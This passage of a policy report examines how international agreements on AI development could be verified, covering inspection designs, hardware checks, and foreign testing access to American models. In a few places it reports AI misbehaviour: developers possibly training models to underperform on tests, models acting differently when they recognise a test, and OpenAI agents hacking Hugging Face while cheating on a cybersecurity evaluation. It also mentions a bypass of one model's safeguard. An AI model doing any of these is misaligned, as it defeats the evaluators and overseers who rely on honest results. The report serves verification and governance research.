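Rerunning a computation may give slightly different results even when the developer is honest, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. A dishonest developer could try to pass off a real discrepancy as one of these differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that an inspector who knows certain details of how modern inference software ran can reproduce its output exactly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides inference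 and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, into blocks that a customer can recompute separately inside protected hardware, allowing for small numerical differences. Both methods make rerunning more practical, but the second is meant for customers checking a company, who face an easier problem than rival governments.

A successful repetition does not prove that the whole run happened as declared, because a developer might construct a false record whose steps appear to fit together. Baker and his colleagues discuss further tests, such as requiring random starting weights and a random order for the data, and checking that each checkpoint shows the strongest memorization of the data used just before it was saved. Researchers have tried these tests in only a few experiments. A random order is also impossible when a model generates new training data as it learns, as many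 recent models do. If only a few stretches of a long record are false, repeating randomly chosen stretches will probably miss them, so inspectors would also need quick tests for every stretch.

This check puts more secrets at risk than any other. The secure computer needs the weights, the code and the data, which together would let a rival copy the model and learn how to build the next one.

### Testing the finished model

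An agreement might instead restrict what a model can do, for example by forbidding the release of any model that would give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Inspectors would then have to test the model. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: making sure they are testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and finding tests that work.

Hashes can solve most of the problem of confirming that the company is running the model inspectors tested, because inspectors can compare the two. Confidential computing could help inspectors test a model while its weights stay hidden, by releasing only a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried confidential tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. These trials were cooperative, so they do not show that the equipment could resist a hostile government.

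A limit on the number of answers also limits how much a test can disclose. Each pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 answers carry at most 1,000 bits. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, so inspectors could not reconstruct it from the answers. But the limit protects knowledge of what the model can do much less well than it protects the weights, because a single "yes" could reveal to a rival that the model can break into a particular kind of military network.

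The inspecting government also has reason to keep its test questions secret, because if the host sees them, the developer can prepare the model to pass. But if the questions are hidden, the host has to worry that some are meant to extract information.

The third problem is the least settled. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still in its early stages, and a developer might train a model to perform badly on them. Testing a model also does not control what it does afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards a more powerful successor.

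### Six layers of verification

Baker and his colleagues combine these methods into six layers. They argue that each layer, once fully developed, could check compliance on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat without being caught.

| Layer | How it would reveal a breach | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Some features exist, but probably not secure enough |
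| Network taps | Traffic does not match the declared work | Suitable devices and methods of analysis need development |
| Power and other sensors | Measurements or repeated samples do not match the records | Needs better analysis and secure computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report a breach | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Employees' accounts conflict | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages expose a breach | In use, but other states can't easily check the findings |

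Baker and his colleagues treat visits to look for undeclared data centres as a supplement to the six layers, because inspectors need to learn from some other source where to look. But most of the technical layers would still require people on site to install devices and check that nobody had tampered with them.

The six layers are also not fully independent. Both kinds of external device rely on secure computers to analyse what they collect, and a flaw in those computers could weaken both. The last three layers depend on people knowing about the breach and revealing it, deliberately or carelessly. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and a secret project of that size would involve many people who could reveal it. But a government could use a much smaller group and watch it closely, which would make whistleblowing, interviews and spying all less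 effective. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people may need to know about the breach.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) agrees that interviews, whistleblowing and intelligence would be easy to start, while methods for checking how chips are used need much more research. That research had little funding when Baker and his colleagues wrote. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one important family of monitoring devices, which is less than ABACC's yearly budget.

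### A data centre that both sides have checked

Several of these checks require a computer that can process the host's secrets without revealing them to the inspectors. As with an information barrier, neither side could trust a machine that the other controlled, so Harack and his colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together.

Suppose China wants to check an American training run. During the run, the American data centre hashes the code, data and weights. Later, the company sends an encrypted copy of them to the neutral centre. Computers there use the hashes to confirm that the copy is genuine, repeat parts of the training and run China's tests. China receives only the agreed results. This is much harder than checking a container for plutonium, because the centre would have to examine millions of files and run programs that change from one inspection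 to the next.

The company could also encrypt its new model with two keys, one held by each side, before the model leaves the chips that trained it. Nobody could use the model until both sides released their keys, which would stop a company from using a forbidden model while inspectors were still checking it. However, China could delay a valuable American product by withholding its key, so an agreement would need a deadline or some way to settle disputes.

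The hashes show that the material has not changed since the data centre recorded it, but not that the data centre recorded everything. Inspectors would still have to check the equipment that produces the hashes and make sure that no other cables or chips could bypass it. For this purpose, Harack and his colleagues would use the confidential computing features already in some chips, new network devices, or perhaps both.

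Nobody yet knows how to build such a centre to the required standard, and Harack and his colleagues list a plan for one among the subjects that need research. Its location would also matter, because a state leaving the agreement could seize a centre on its territory. Harack and his colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. This is more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart's view that most methods need years of research before they can be used, though both estimates could be right if governments started soon.

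### When inspectors replace technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments would not have to wait for all this equipment, because greater physical access can often replace it. Inspectors can count chips in person if the chips can't report their own location securely, and can stay at the site if remote sensors are unreliable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly concludes that states would probably need to either monitor continuously on site or switch chips off until the technology is ready.

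Inspectors can substitute for monitoring devices because a person can investigate many things that nobody has yet built a device to measure, but this also exposes more of the host's secrets. A location signal shows roughly where a chip is, while an inspector who comes to count the chips may also notice the cooling system, the spare capacity and the name of a military contractor on a door. Inspectors might also need temporary access to the code that produced the power readings in order to interpret them. Baker and his colleagues mention a possible future alternative, AI auditors whose memory could be erased after each inspection, but both sides would first have to trust the auditor.

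This is a difficult version of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. An agreement made soon would depend on the most intrusive methods, when the two governments had the least experience of inspecting each other's AI sites. Waiting for better devices would protect more secrets, but companies would keep building more powerful models in the meantime.

Checking that chips are switched off is an exception, since it needs physical access but reveals almost nothing about any model. An inspector can watch a meter and check the seals on the power supply. However, the host loses the use of expensive equipment. A shutdown might suit an agreement to stop large training runs altogether, but it would not help states that wanted to keep using their chips for permitted work.

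### What inspectors could miss

Even perfect inspections of declared sites would not find a secret data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls this the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do much of the research themselves. A hidden site would then need chips but few scientists.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, if the owner makes no special effort to conceal them. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check. The estimate rests largely on one study, in which a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that was deliberately hiding a site might conceal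 more than 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000.

Whether a site of 10,000 chips matters depends on the limit. Proposals often set a maximum number of calculations for training a model, and the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collect range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the limits in these times:

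| Limit on calculations | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | nearly 8 years |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips could therefore break the lowest limit in a few days but would be of little use for breaking the highest. The same applies to the sampling example, since 1% of a million chips is also 10,000. A sample designed to detect that many altered chips might be adequate under the highest limit but far too small under the lowest.

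Better methods also let developers achieve the same result with less computing. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. After four years it would take 6,250, fewer than satellites can reliably find. Inspectors could truthfully report that no state had exceeded the computing limit, even though several had acquired the capability it was meant to prevent. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to inspect many more sites in many more countries.

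Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to follow chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Any older chips missed in that first inventory would remain untracked, but they would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Baker and his colleagues doubt that any system could prevent violations indefinitely. They expect such a system mainly to give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

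## What foreign access to AI developers exists now

No treaty gives foreign officials the right to enter an American or Chinese AI data centre. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, comes closest to outside inspection by testing American models, usually before public release. In September 2026 the White House interrupted some of this testing with only a request to two companies. The European Commission has stronger legal powers, but they apply to companies that sell in Europe and do not let its officials into sites in the United States or China.

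### How Britain tests American models

Britain set up AISI in 2023. Its staff measure what a model can do in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and look for ways around the model's safety rules. No British law obliges companies to submit their models, so the institute depends on their consent. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, its director, Henry de Zoete, refers to "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

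The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the institute's first two years of tests. The best models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, when one model completed a task that would normally require up to ten years' experience. Models helped people without scientific training do laboratory work they could not do before. The institute needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for the next, but it still found some way past the protections of every system it tested.

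Newer models can do more than these figures suggest, but the tests show what outsiders can establish without visiting a site. Similar tests could help check an agreement that restricted what companies may release. They would be much less useful for checking a limit on training, because a company could train a forbidden model and never submit it.

### Two models closed to foreigners

The US government has been building its own system of early testing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had a partnership with Anthropic. On 2 June an executive order created a voluntary review of powerful new models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the government would see these models before any other trusted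 partner.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it obtained a licence. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, according to a University of Surrey analysis, so it cut off every customer, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Pentagon and other US agencies reportedly kept using the company's most advanced models.

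The government had told Anthropic about a way to bypass a safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from identifying weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find (teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). S&P Global reports that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Fear of foreign spies may explain why the order was based on nationality, but it does not explain well why the order covered allied cyber defenders, or why an American criminal who knew the bypass was less of a concern.

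Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department, for the first time, treated giving someone access to a model as an export. On that reading, a foreign inspector who typed questions into a model could need an American licence, even if the weights never left the building.

Britain asked for an exemption over the following weekend and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, but the terms of access changed. SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Fable 5 came back on 1 July with nationality checks and that only approved organisations could use Mythos 5.

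In August the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that Europeans had lost access because of a domestic American decision that they had no say in and could not appeal. The University of Surrey analysis recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee would at least give a government grounds for complaint, but it would be hard to enforce against the country where the developers are based.

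### Britain loses its early access and gets it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting Britain's AISI test it first, although it had given access to similar American bodies. ITPro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. De Zoete wrote that, according to the company, no organisation outside the United States had access. It is unclear whether Washington was responsible for AISI's exclusion. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it was, while Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

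The evidence is clearer for the models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. Sources told Politico that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. British officials had already told the Financial Times they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

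A government has some reason to want to see a model that may be good at hacking before others do, because it can repair its own systems before they learn what the model can do. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was less consistent than the official suggested or the American tests finished early enough for Britain to run its own before the release. Nobody publicly accused AISI of leaking secrets or misusing its access.

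On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that AISI would regain early access. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

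The reversal allows American companies to share their models with AISI but does not require them to. It also leaves Britain in a weaker position than the United States was in under the missile treaties, because Britain has no comparable access to withhold in return. Even the IAEA's voluntary-offer agreements set out their rules in writing, but Washington was able to stop AISI's tests without notice or an agreed procedure.

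### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, so it does not have to rely on companies' goodwill. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a software connection or other technical means, including source code.

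The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, limit a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw the model from that market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

It is unclear how far the Commission has used these powers. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), it had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when the American order came in June. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules then, so the access probably depended on Anthropic's agreement.

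The Commission's power over companies in its market does not give it a right to enter sites in another state. If it suspected that an American developer had trained an undeclared dangerous model in Texas, it could demand the training records and fine the developer for withholding them, but it could send officials into the data centre only if the United States allowed it. France agreed by treaty to admit Euratom's inspectors, but the United States has made no such promise about its data centres.

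The Commission's power also depends on the company wanting to do business in Europe, so a laboratory that worked only for the American or Chinese armed forces would be out of reach. The AI Act also exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so, like Euratom's rules, it does not cover the military capabilities that would worry a rival.

Another order like the one in June could forbid a developer to give Commission officials access to a model unless it had an American licence, even if European law required that access. The developer would then have to obtain a licence, break one of the laws or leave the European market. The size of that market gives the Commission some influence over the choice, which a small country acting alone would not have.

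### Evaluators with desks and badges

Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model may cause harm while the company is still using it internally, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. This happened during development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo does external testing and benefits if companies commission more of it, but the incident supports its argument.

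Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to place independent evaluators inside his company. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), they would have desks, badges and access to training and safety procedures. They could also publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control, including "the access they received or didn't receive", so readers could see where the company had limited the evaluation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

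Later that month, leading American developers signed a voluntary White House accord promising to work with external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for its work. The two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. In October Anthropic also began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its risk assessments.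 Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they assess.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The companies wrote these commitments themselves, so outsiders have little recourse if they don't fully honour them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start with a company's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them in public. That would make it easier to tell whether an evaluation had achieved anything.

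Some of the organisations have foreign roots. Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin, and Faculty, its AI business, started in London, as did Apollo. It is unclear how many of the evaluators are foreign nationals. None of them represents a foreign government, and a government that distrusted the United States would have little reason to accept their word. They might still help with future inspections by working out what an outsider needs to see and how to protect the rest.

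Officials have more power over developers in China, but they too are inspecting their own country's companies. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese rules apply mainly when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. He compares the two countries by who gets access and when:

| | Who gets access | What they can examine | When |
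|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators in the US | Private firms and non-profits | Training, testing and safety practices | During development |
| Chinese regulators | State officials | Training data, labelling and algorithms | Mainly around and after the launch of a public service |

China's AI safety guidance calls for developers to check safety during training and lists risks such as models deceiving their evaluators. But it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to stay inside a company during model development.

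Foreigners can study some Chinese models without permission, because several Chinese companies publish their weights for anyone to download. AISI could test such a model on its own computers, and Beijing could not withdraw the copy. This is better access to the finished model than AISI gets from most American developers. But this access reveals little about how the company trained the model, and nothing about models the company has not released.

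### What governments are asking for

The clearest request for outside checks came from states that do not lead in AI. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory pre-release testing by qualified experts with enough access to judge the risks. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Norway and Singapore. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*).

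A body with that task might eventually send inspectors to the United States and China, but the statement asks governments only to consider creating one. The statement shows that many governments want a way to check the leading developers. But the United States and China, which could open the most important sites, did not sign it, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India.

The Trump administration had already taken the opposite position. A White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The administration has been more willing to impose requirements at home. In October its AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models (The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*).

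The United States and China announced a separate dialogue and incident channel after their September summit, but neither includes inspections. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was not clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could use the channel to say that the attack was an accident, but Beijing would have no right to check that claim against the American developer's records.

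In early November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could be useful groundwork, since similar methods would make a rival's test results easier to interpret, but each country would still test its own models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

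The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position sounds more favourable to international rules, but it demands little of China as long as nobody asks to check that Chinese developers follow them.

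Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This promise would be among the hardest to verify by inspection, because an inspector would need to see how a command system worked in a crisis, and either army could change the software after the visit.

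Other governments have kept pressing for common rules. All UN members were invited to a meeting in Geneva in July, their first on AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". The next test of that effort was to be the G20 summit that Trump was hosting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI was one of its three main themes, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes an agenda centred on deregulation and innovation.

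Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and will hold its summit in Manchester in November, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on advanced AI. AISI's experience gives Britain some authority in those talks, but the American government he will be negotiating with could interrupt the institute's early access again.

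## How the three arrangements could be applied to AI

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare their large training runs. Before a developer starts a run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, its government reports the site, the dates, the number of chips and the expected amount of computing. The agreement doesn't forbid any runs, so a government would breach it by leaving out a run or reporting one as much smaller than it was. Each country accepts twelve inspections a year. Inspectors count chips, read electricity meters and compare the data centre's job records with the declaration, using equipment that shows them only the results both countries have agreed to reveal.

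This agreement and its numbers are invented. The inspectors could be Americans and Chinese working through a joint secretariat, national teams taking turns, or the staff of an agency drawn largely from excluded states. These options can be compared using a case in which an American company declares a training run on 50,000 chips in Iowa, and the site then uses a third more electricity than the run should need. The extra power might go to an inefficient cooling system or to about 17,000 undeclared chips. If each of those chips performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, they could finish a secret run above the agreement's limit in about six months.

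### A joint secretariat

The secretariat would resemble ABACC, with equal numbers of American and Chinese officials. Each country's inspectors would visit the other's sites. For eight of the twelve visits, the secretariat would draw a site at random from the declared list. The visiting government would choose the sites for the other four and could name any large data centre, declared or not. China would probably use one of these visits to inspect a data centre in Iowa.

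Once a year, each government could strike names off the other's list of inspectors. It could not reject anyone after the secretariat had announced a team, which is also the rule for chemical weapons inspections.

The host would give a rival's experts narrow access, because they could do the most harm with anything else they noticed. In Iowa they would see the chip count, the meter readings and a yes or no on whether the job records matched the declaration. They would not see the company's code or learn what its model could do. Their report would go to the secretariat and both governments. Other countries would learn only how many visits had taken place and how many the hosts had refused.

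If the United States refused the visit, a commission with equal numbers from each side would probably deadlock. The agreement could avoid this by requiring a host to switch off the chips at any site that inspectors had not entered within three days. The United States might ignore this requirement too, but it would then be openly breaking a rule instead of arguing about an inspection.

The closest published proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It goes much further than an exchange of declarations, since it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site before they began. A technical body would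 examine the code and data under supervision and pass all the information it gathered to both governments. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away.

The MIRI draft also provides for challenge inspections. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and officials may meanwhile check people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But a council decides whether to inspect, and it acts only by consensus. Its first two members are the United States and China, so the United States could block a challenge inspection in Iowa.

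Under the draft, chips would be switched off if the technical body could not be sure how their owner was using them. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, including those about its own sites. If Washington used its veto, China would have to act alone. A state in that position would be expected to try measures such as sanctions and visa bans first, but the draft also allows sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. A secretariat needs a milder penalty that the host can't veto. The random choice of sites and the three-day rule are invented for that purpose and are not in the draft.

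### National teams taking turns

In a rotation, the United States and China would each receive twelve visits, three from the other and one from each of nine other states. Under Open Skies, most members used their flights to observe Russia and made hardly any over the United States. To prevent a similar imbalance, each of the nine would have to visit both countries every year. The timetable would stay in force until all eleven governments agreed on a new one, so a quarrel between two members could not stop everyone's visits.

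The visiting team would choose the site and name it only after landing, as missile inspectors did. All member states would receive the same power readings, so a Brazilian team could use them to choose a site in Iowa, fly to Chicago and then announce its destination. The United States could reject up to two individuals on the team but could not cancel Brazil's turn, so Brazil would bring reserve inspectors.

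Every team would use the same equipment and checklist, which all the members would have tested beforehand. A Brazilian team would see the same readings as a Chinese one but might be slower to spot a false explanation for them. The team would report to all eleven governments whether the declaration had passed each check. The detailed measurements would stay at the site, sealed by both the host and the visitors, in case of a dispute.

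If the United States turned the Brazilian team away from a site in Iowa, the next team on the timetable could go there within a week. If it refused that team as well, it would lose its own visits to China until it admitted one. The nine other states would keep inspecting China, whereas the breakdown of New START ended inspections in both countries. The penalty would be weaker if Washington had good satellites and spies, because it might then care less about losing its visits.

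Harack and colleagues describe a similar approach, *peer certification*, in which states send groups of experts to inspect each other's compliance. Their example is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose members evaluate each other's measures against money laundering. They mention the idea only briefly and do not say how states would divide the visits. The quotas, the fixed timetable and the duty to visit both incumbents are invented here and modelled mainly on Open Skies.

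### An agency staffed by outsiders

The third possibility is an agency with about 100 inspectors, 80 of them from countries other than the United States and China. The American and Chinese staff would help design equipment and analyse results at headquarters but would not go on inspections. The agency would choose all the sites itself, eight at random and four because of unusual readings. The electricity use in Iowa would be enough to trigger a visit, so no government would have to accuse the United States.

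Each incumbent could remove up to one in ten inspectors from the agency's list every year without giving a reason. This low limit would let a host exclude a few people it suspected of spying, but not everyone who knew its data centres well. The team in Iowa would count chips and read meters. The company would encrypt the more sensitive records and send them to a neutral data centre, which would return only a yes or no. An inspector from an excluded state would never handle the model weights.

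Harack and colleagues suggest putting such a centre in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both parties might insist on being able to wipe or destroy its computers if someone attacked the building. With several centres in different countries, no host could extract concessions by threatening to close one. Harack and colleagues doubt that a host would gain much diplomatic power from the arrangement anyway.

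The agency would send its reports to all its members and publish a short version. If the United States refused a visit, the agency would announce that it could not confirm the American declaration, and the members could vote on a penalty. Haydn Belfield proposes a stronger incentive in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his plan, only states that met an international AI agency's standards could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. This would be a powerful threat against a country that buys its chips abroad, but it would have the least effect on the two countries the agency was meant to inspect. American companies and allies of the United States control most of the supply, and China has been developing its own chips under American export controls.

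Belfield would build his agency in five phases:

1. National AI institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes share their results and methods.
3. Governments agree on common standards at international summits.
4. The agency checks whether companies keep their published promises and tries out remote monitoring.
5. Inspectors make trial visits to the largest data centres.

He regards inspections as a long-term goal and points out that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its model inspection rules. He expects the AI agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because its members would fear Chinese espionage. That agency might be able to inspect a data centre in Iowa but would have no right to enter a Chinese one.

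Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want a new organisation. They would model its institutions on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention and its monitoring on the international network of 337 facilities for detecting nuclear tests. The agency would continuously monitor power use, chip exports, cloud computing use and data that companies volunteered. It would send inspectors to investigate anomalies, respond to requests from member states and routinely visit the most important sites. Neither this plan nor Belfield's reserves most jobs for people from excluded states, so that feature is invented, as are the limits on rejecting inspectors.

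Chennery and colleagues, another team from the same research sprint, would start with what they call bilateral oversight, meaning that a government supervises its own AI laboratories, not that the United States and China inspect each other. Governments would meanwhile prepare the institutions for an international inspectorate. If national regulators already kept good records, foreign inspectors would have something to check when they arrived. Until then, however, China would have to rely on the US government's account of the site in Iowa.

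### The designs compared

| | Joint secretariat | Rotating teams | Outsider agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the site** | Random draw for eight visits, rival for four | Visiting team | Agency, at random or after unusual readings |
| **Who may refuse an inspector** | Host, once a year and before any team is announced | Host, up to two people per visit | Host, one in ten on the list each year |
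| **What the team sees** | Chips, meters and a yes or no on job records | The same, with equipment all members have tested | Chips and meters; a neutral centre checks the records |
| **Who receives the report** | Both governments | All eleven governments | All members, with a short public version |
| **What follows a refusal** | Host must switch off the chips after three days | Another team tries, then the host loses its own visits | Public notice and a vote on penalties |
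| **Closest published proposal** | MIRI draft | Peer certification in Harack and colleagues | Andersson Sundén and colleagues; Belfield |

The joint secretariat would be the easiest to set up because only two governments would have to agree. It would give each the evidence it is most likely to trust, but it would help other states the least. The agency would help excluded states the most, though the United States and China would have to accept inspectors from countries that had no comparable data centres to open in return.

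### How many visits are worth the risk

Each visit gives inspectors another chance to find a breach and another chance to carry off a secret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a breach is under way and each visit has a 10% chance of catching it. Each visit also has a 1% chance of causing a serious leak. If the visits are independent, twelve of them give:

*chance of catching the breach = 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%*

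*chance of at least one serious leak = 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%*

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how bad a leak would be. If a leak cost the same as a missed breach, twelve visits would clearly be worthwhile. If it cost more than about 6.3 times as much, the two countries would be better off with no visits than with twelve. They might still want a smaller number, because the first few visits add most to the chance of catching the breach. The best number falls quickly as leaks become more costly:

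| Cost of a leak compared with a missed breach | Best number of visits a year |
|---|---|
| The same | 25 |
| 5 times | 8 |
| 10 times | None, since even one visit only breaks even |
| 20 times | None |

The table assumes that there is a breach to find. Visits to an honest host carry the same risk of a leak but have no breach to detect. If the chance of a breach in a given year were one in five, the best number of visits would fall from 25 to 8, assuming a leak did as much harm as a missed breach. If a leak did five times as much harm, even one visit would be too many. The calculation leaves out deterrence, which may be the main benefit of regular visits.

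Sending inspectors who see less does not necessarily help. Suppose outsiders using stricter equipment were half as likely to catch a breach and half as likely to cause a leak on each visit. Over twelve visits, the chance of detection would be about 46% and the risk of a leak about 6%. To restore a 71% chance of detection, the agency would need 24 visits, which would raise the risk of a leak back to 11%. Stricter equipment would help only if it reduced leaks proportionally more than detection. If it cut the risk of a leak to 0.1% per visit and left detection at 10%, the risk of a leak over twelve visits would be about 1%.

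Assuming that the inspections are independent is also generous. If the host had found a way to fool the inspectors' equipment, all twelve teams might miss the breach for the same reason, and the chance of catching it could stay near 10%. Rotation has the advantage that teams from different countries might ask different questions, but they would share any fault in the common equipment. Leaks can also build up, because an inspector who returns every month may piece together facts that were harmless on the first visit.

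### Whether outsiders could do the work

Few people outside the leading companies have trained a model on tens of thousands of chips. An inspector without that experience might accept a false explanation for the extra electricity in Iowa, or treat an ordinary fault as a breach.

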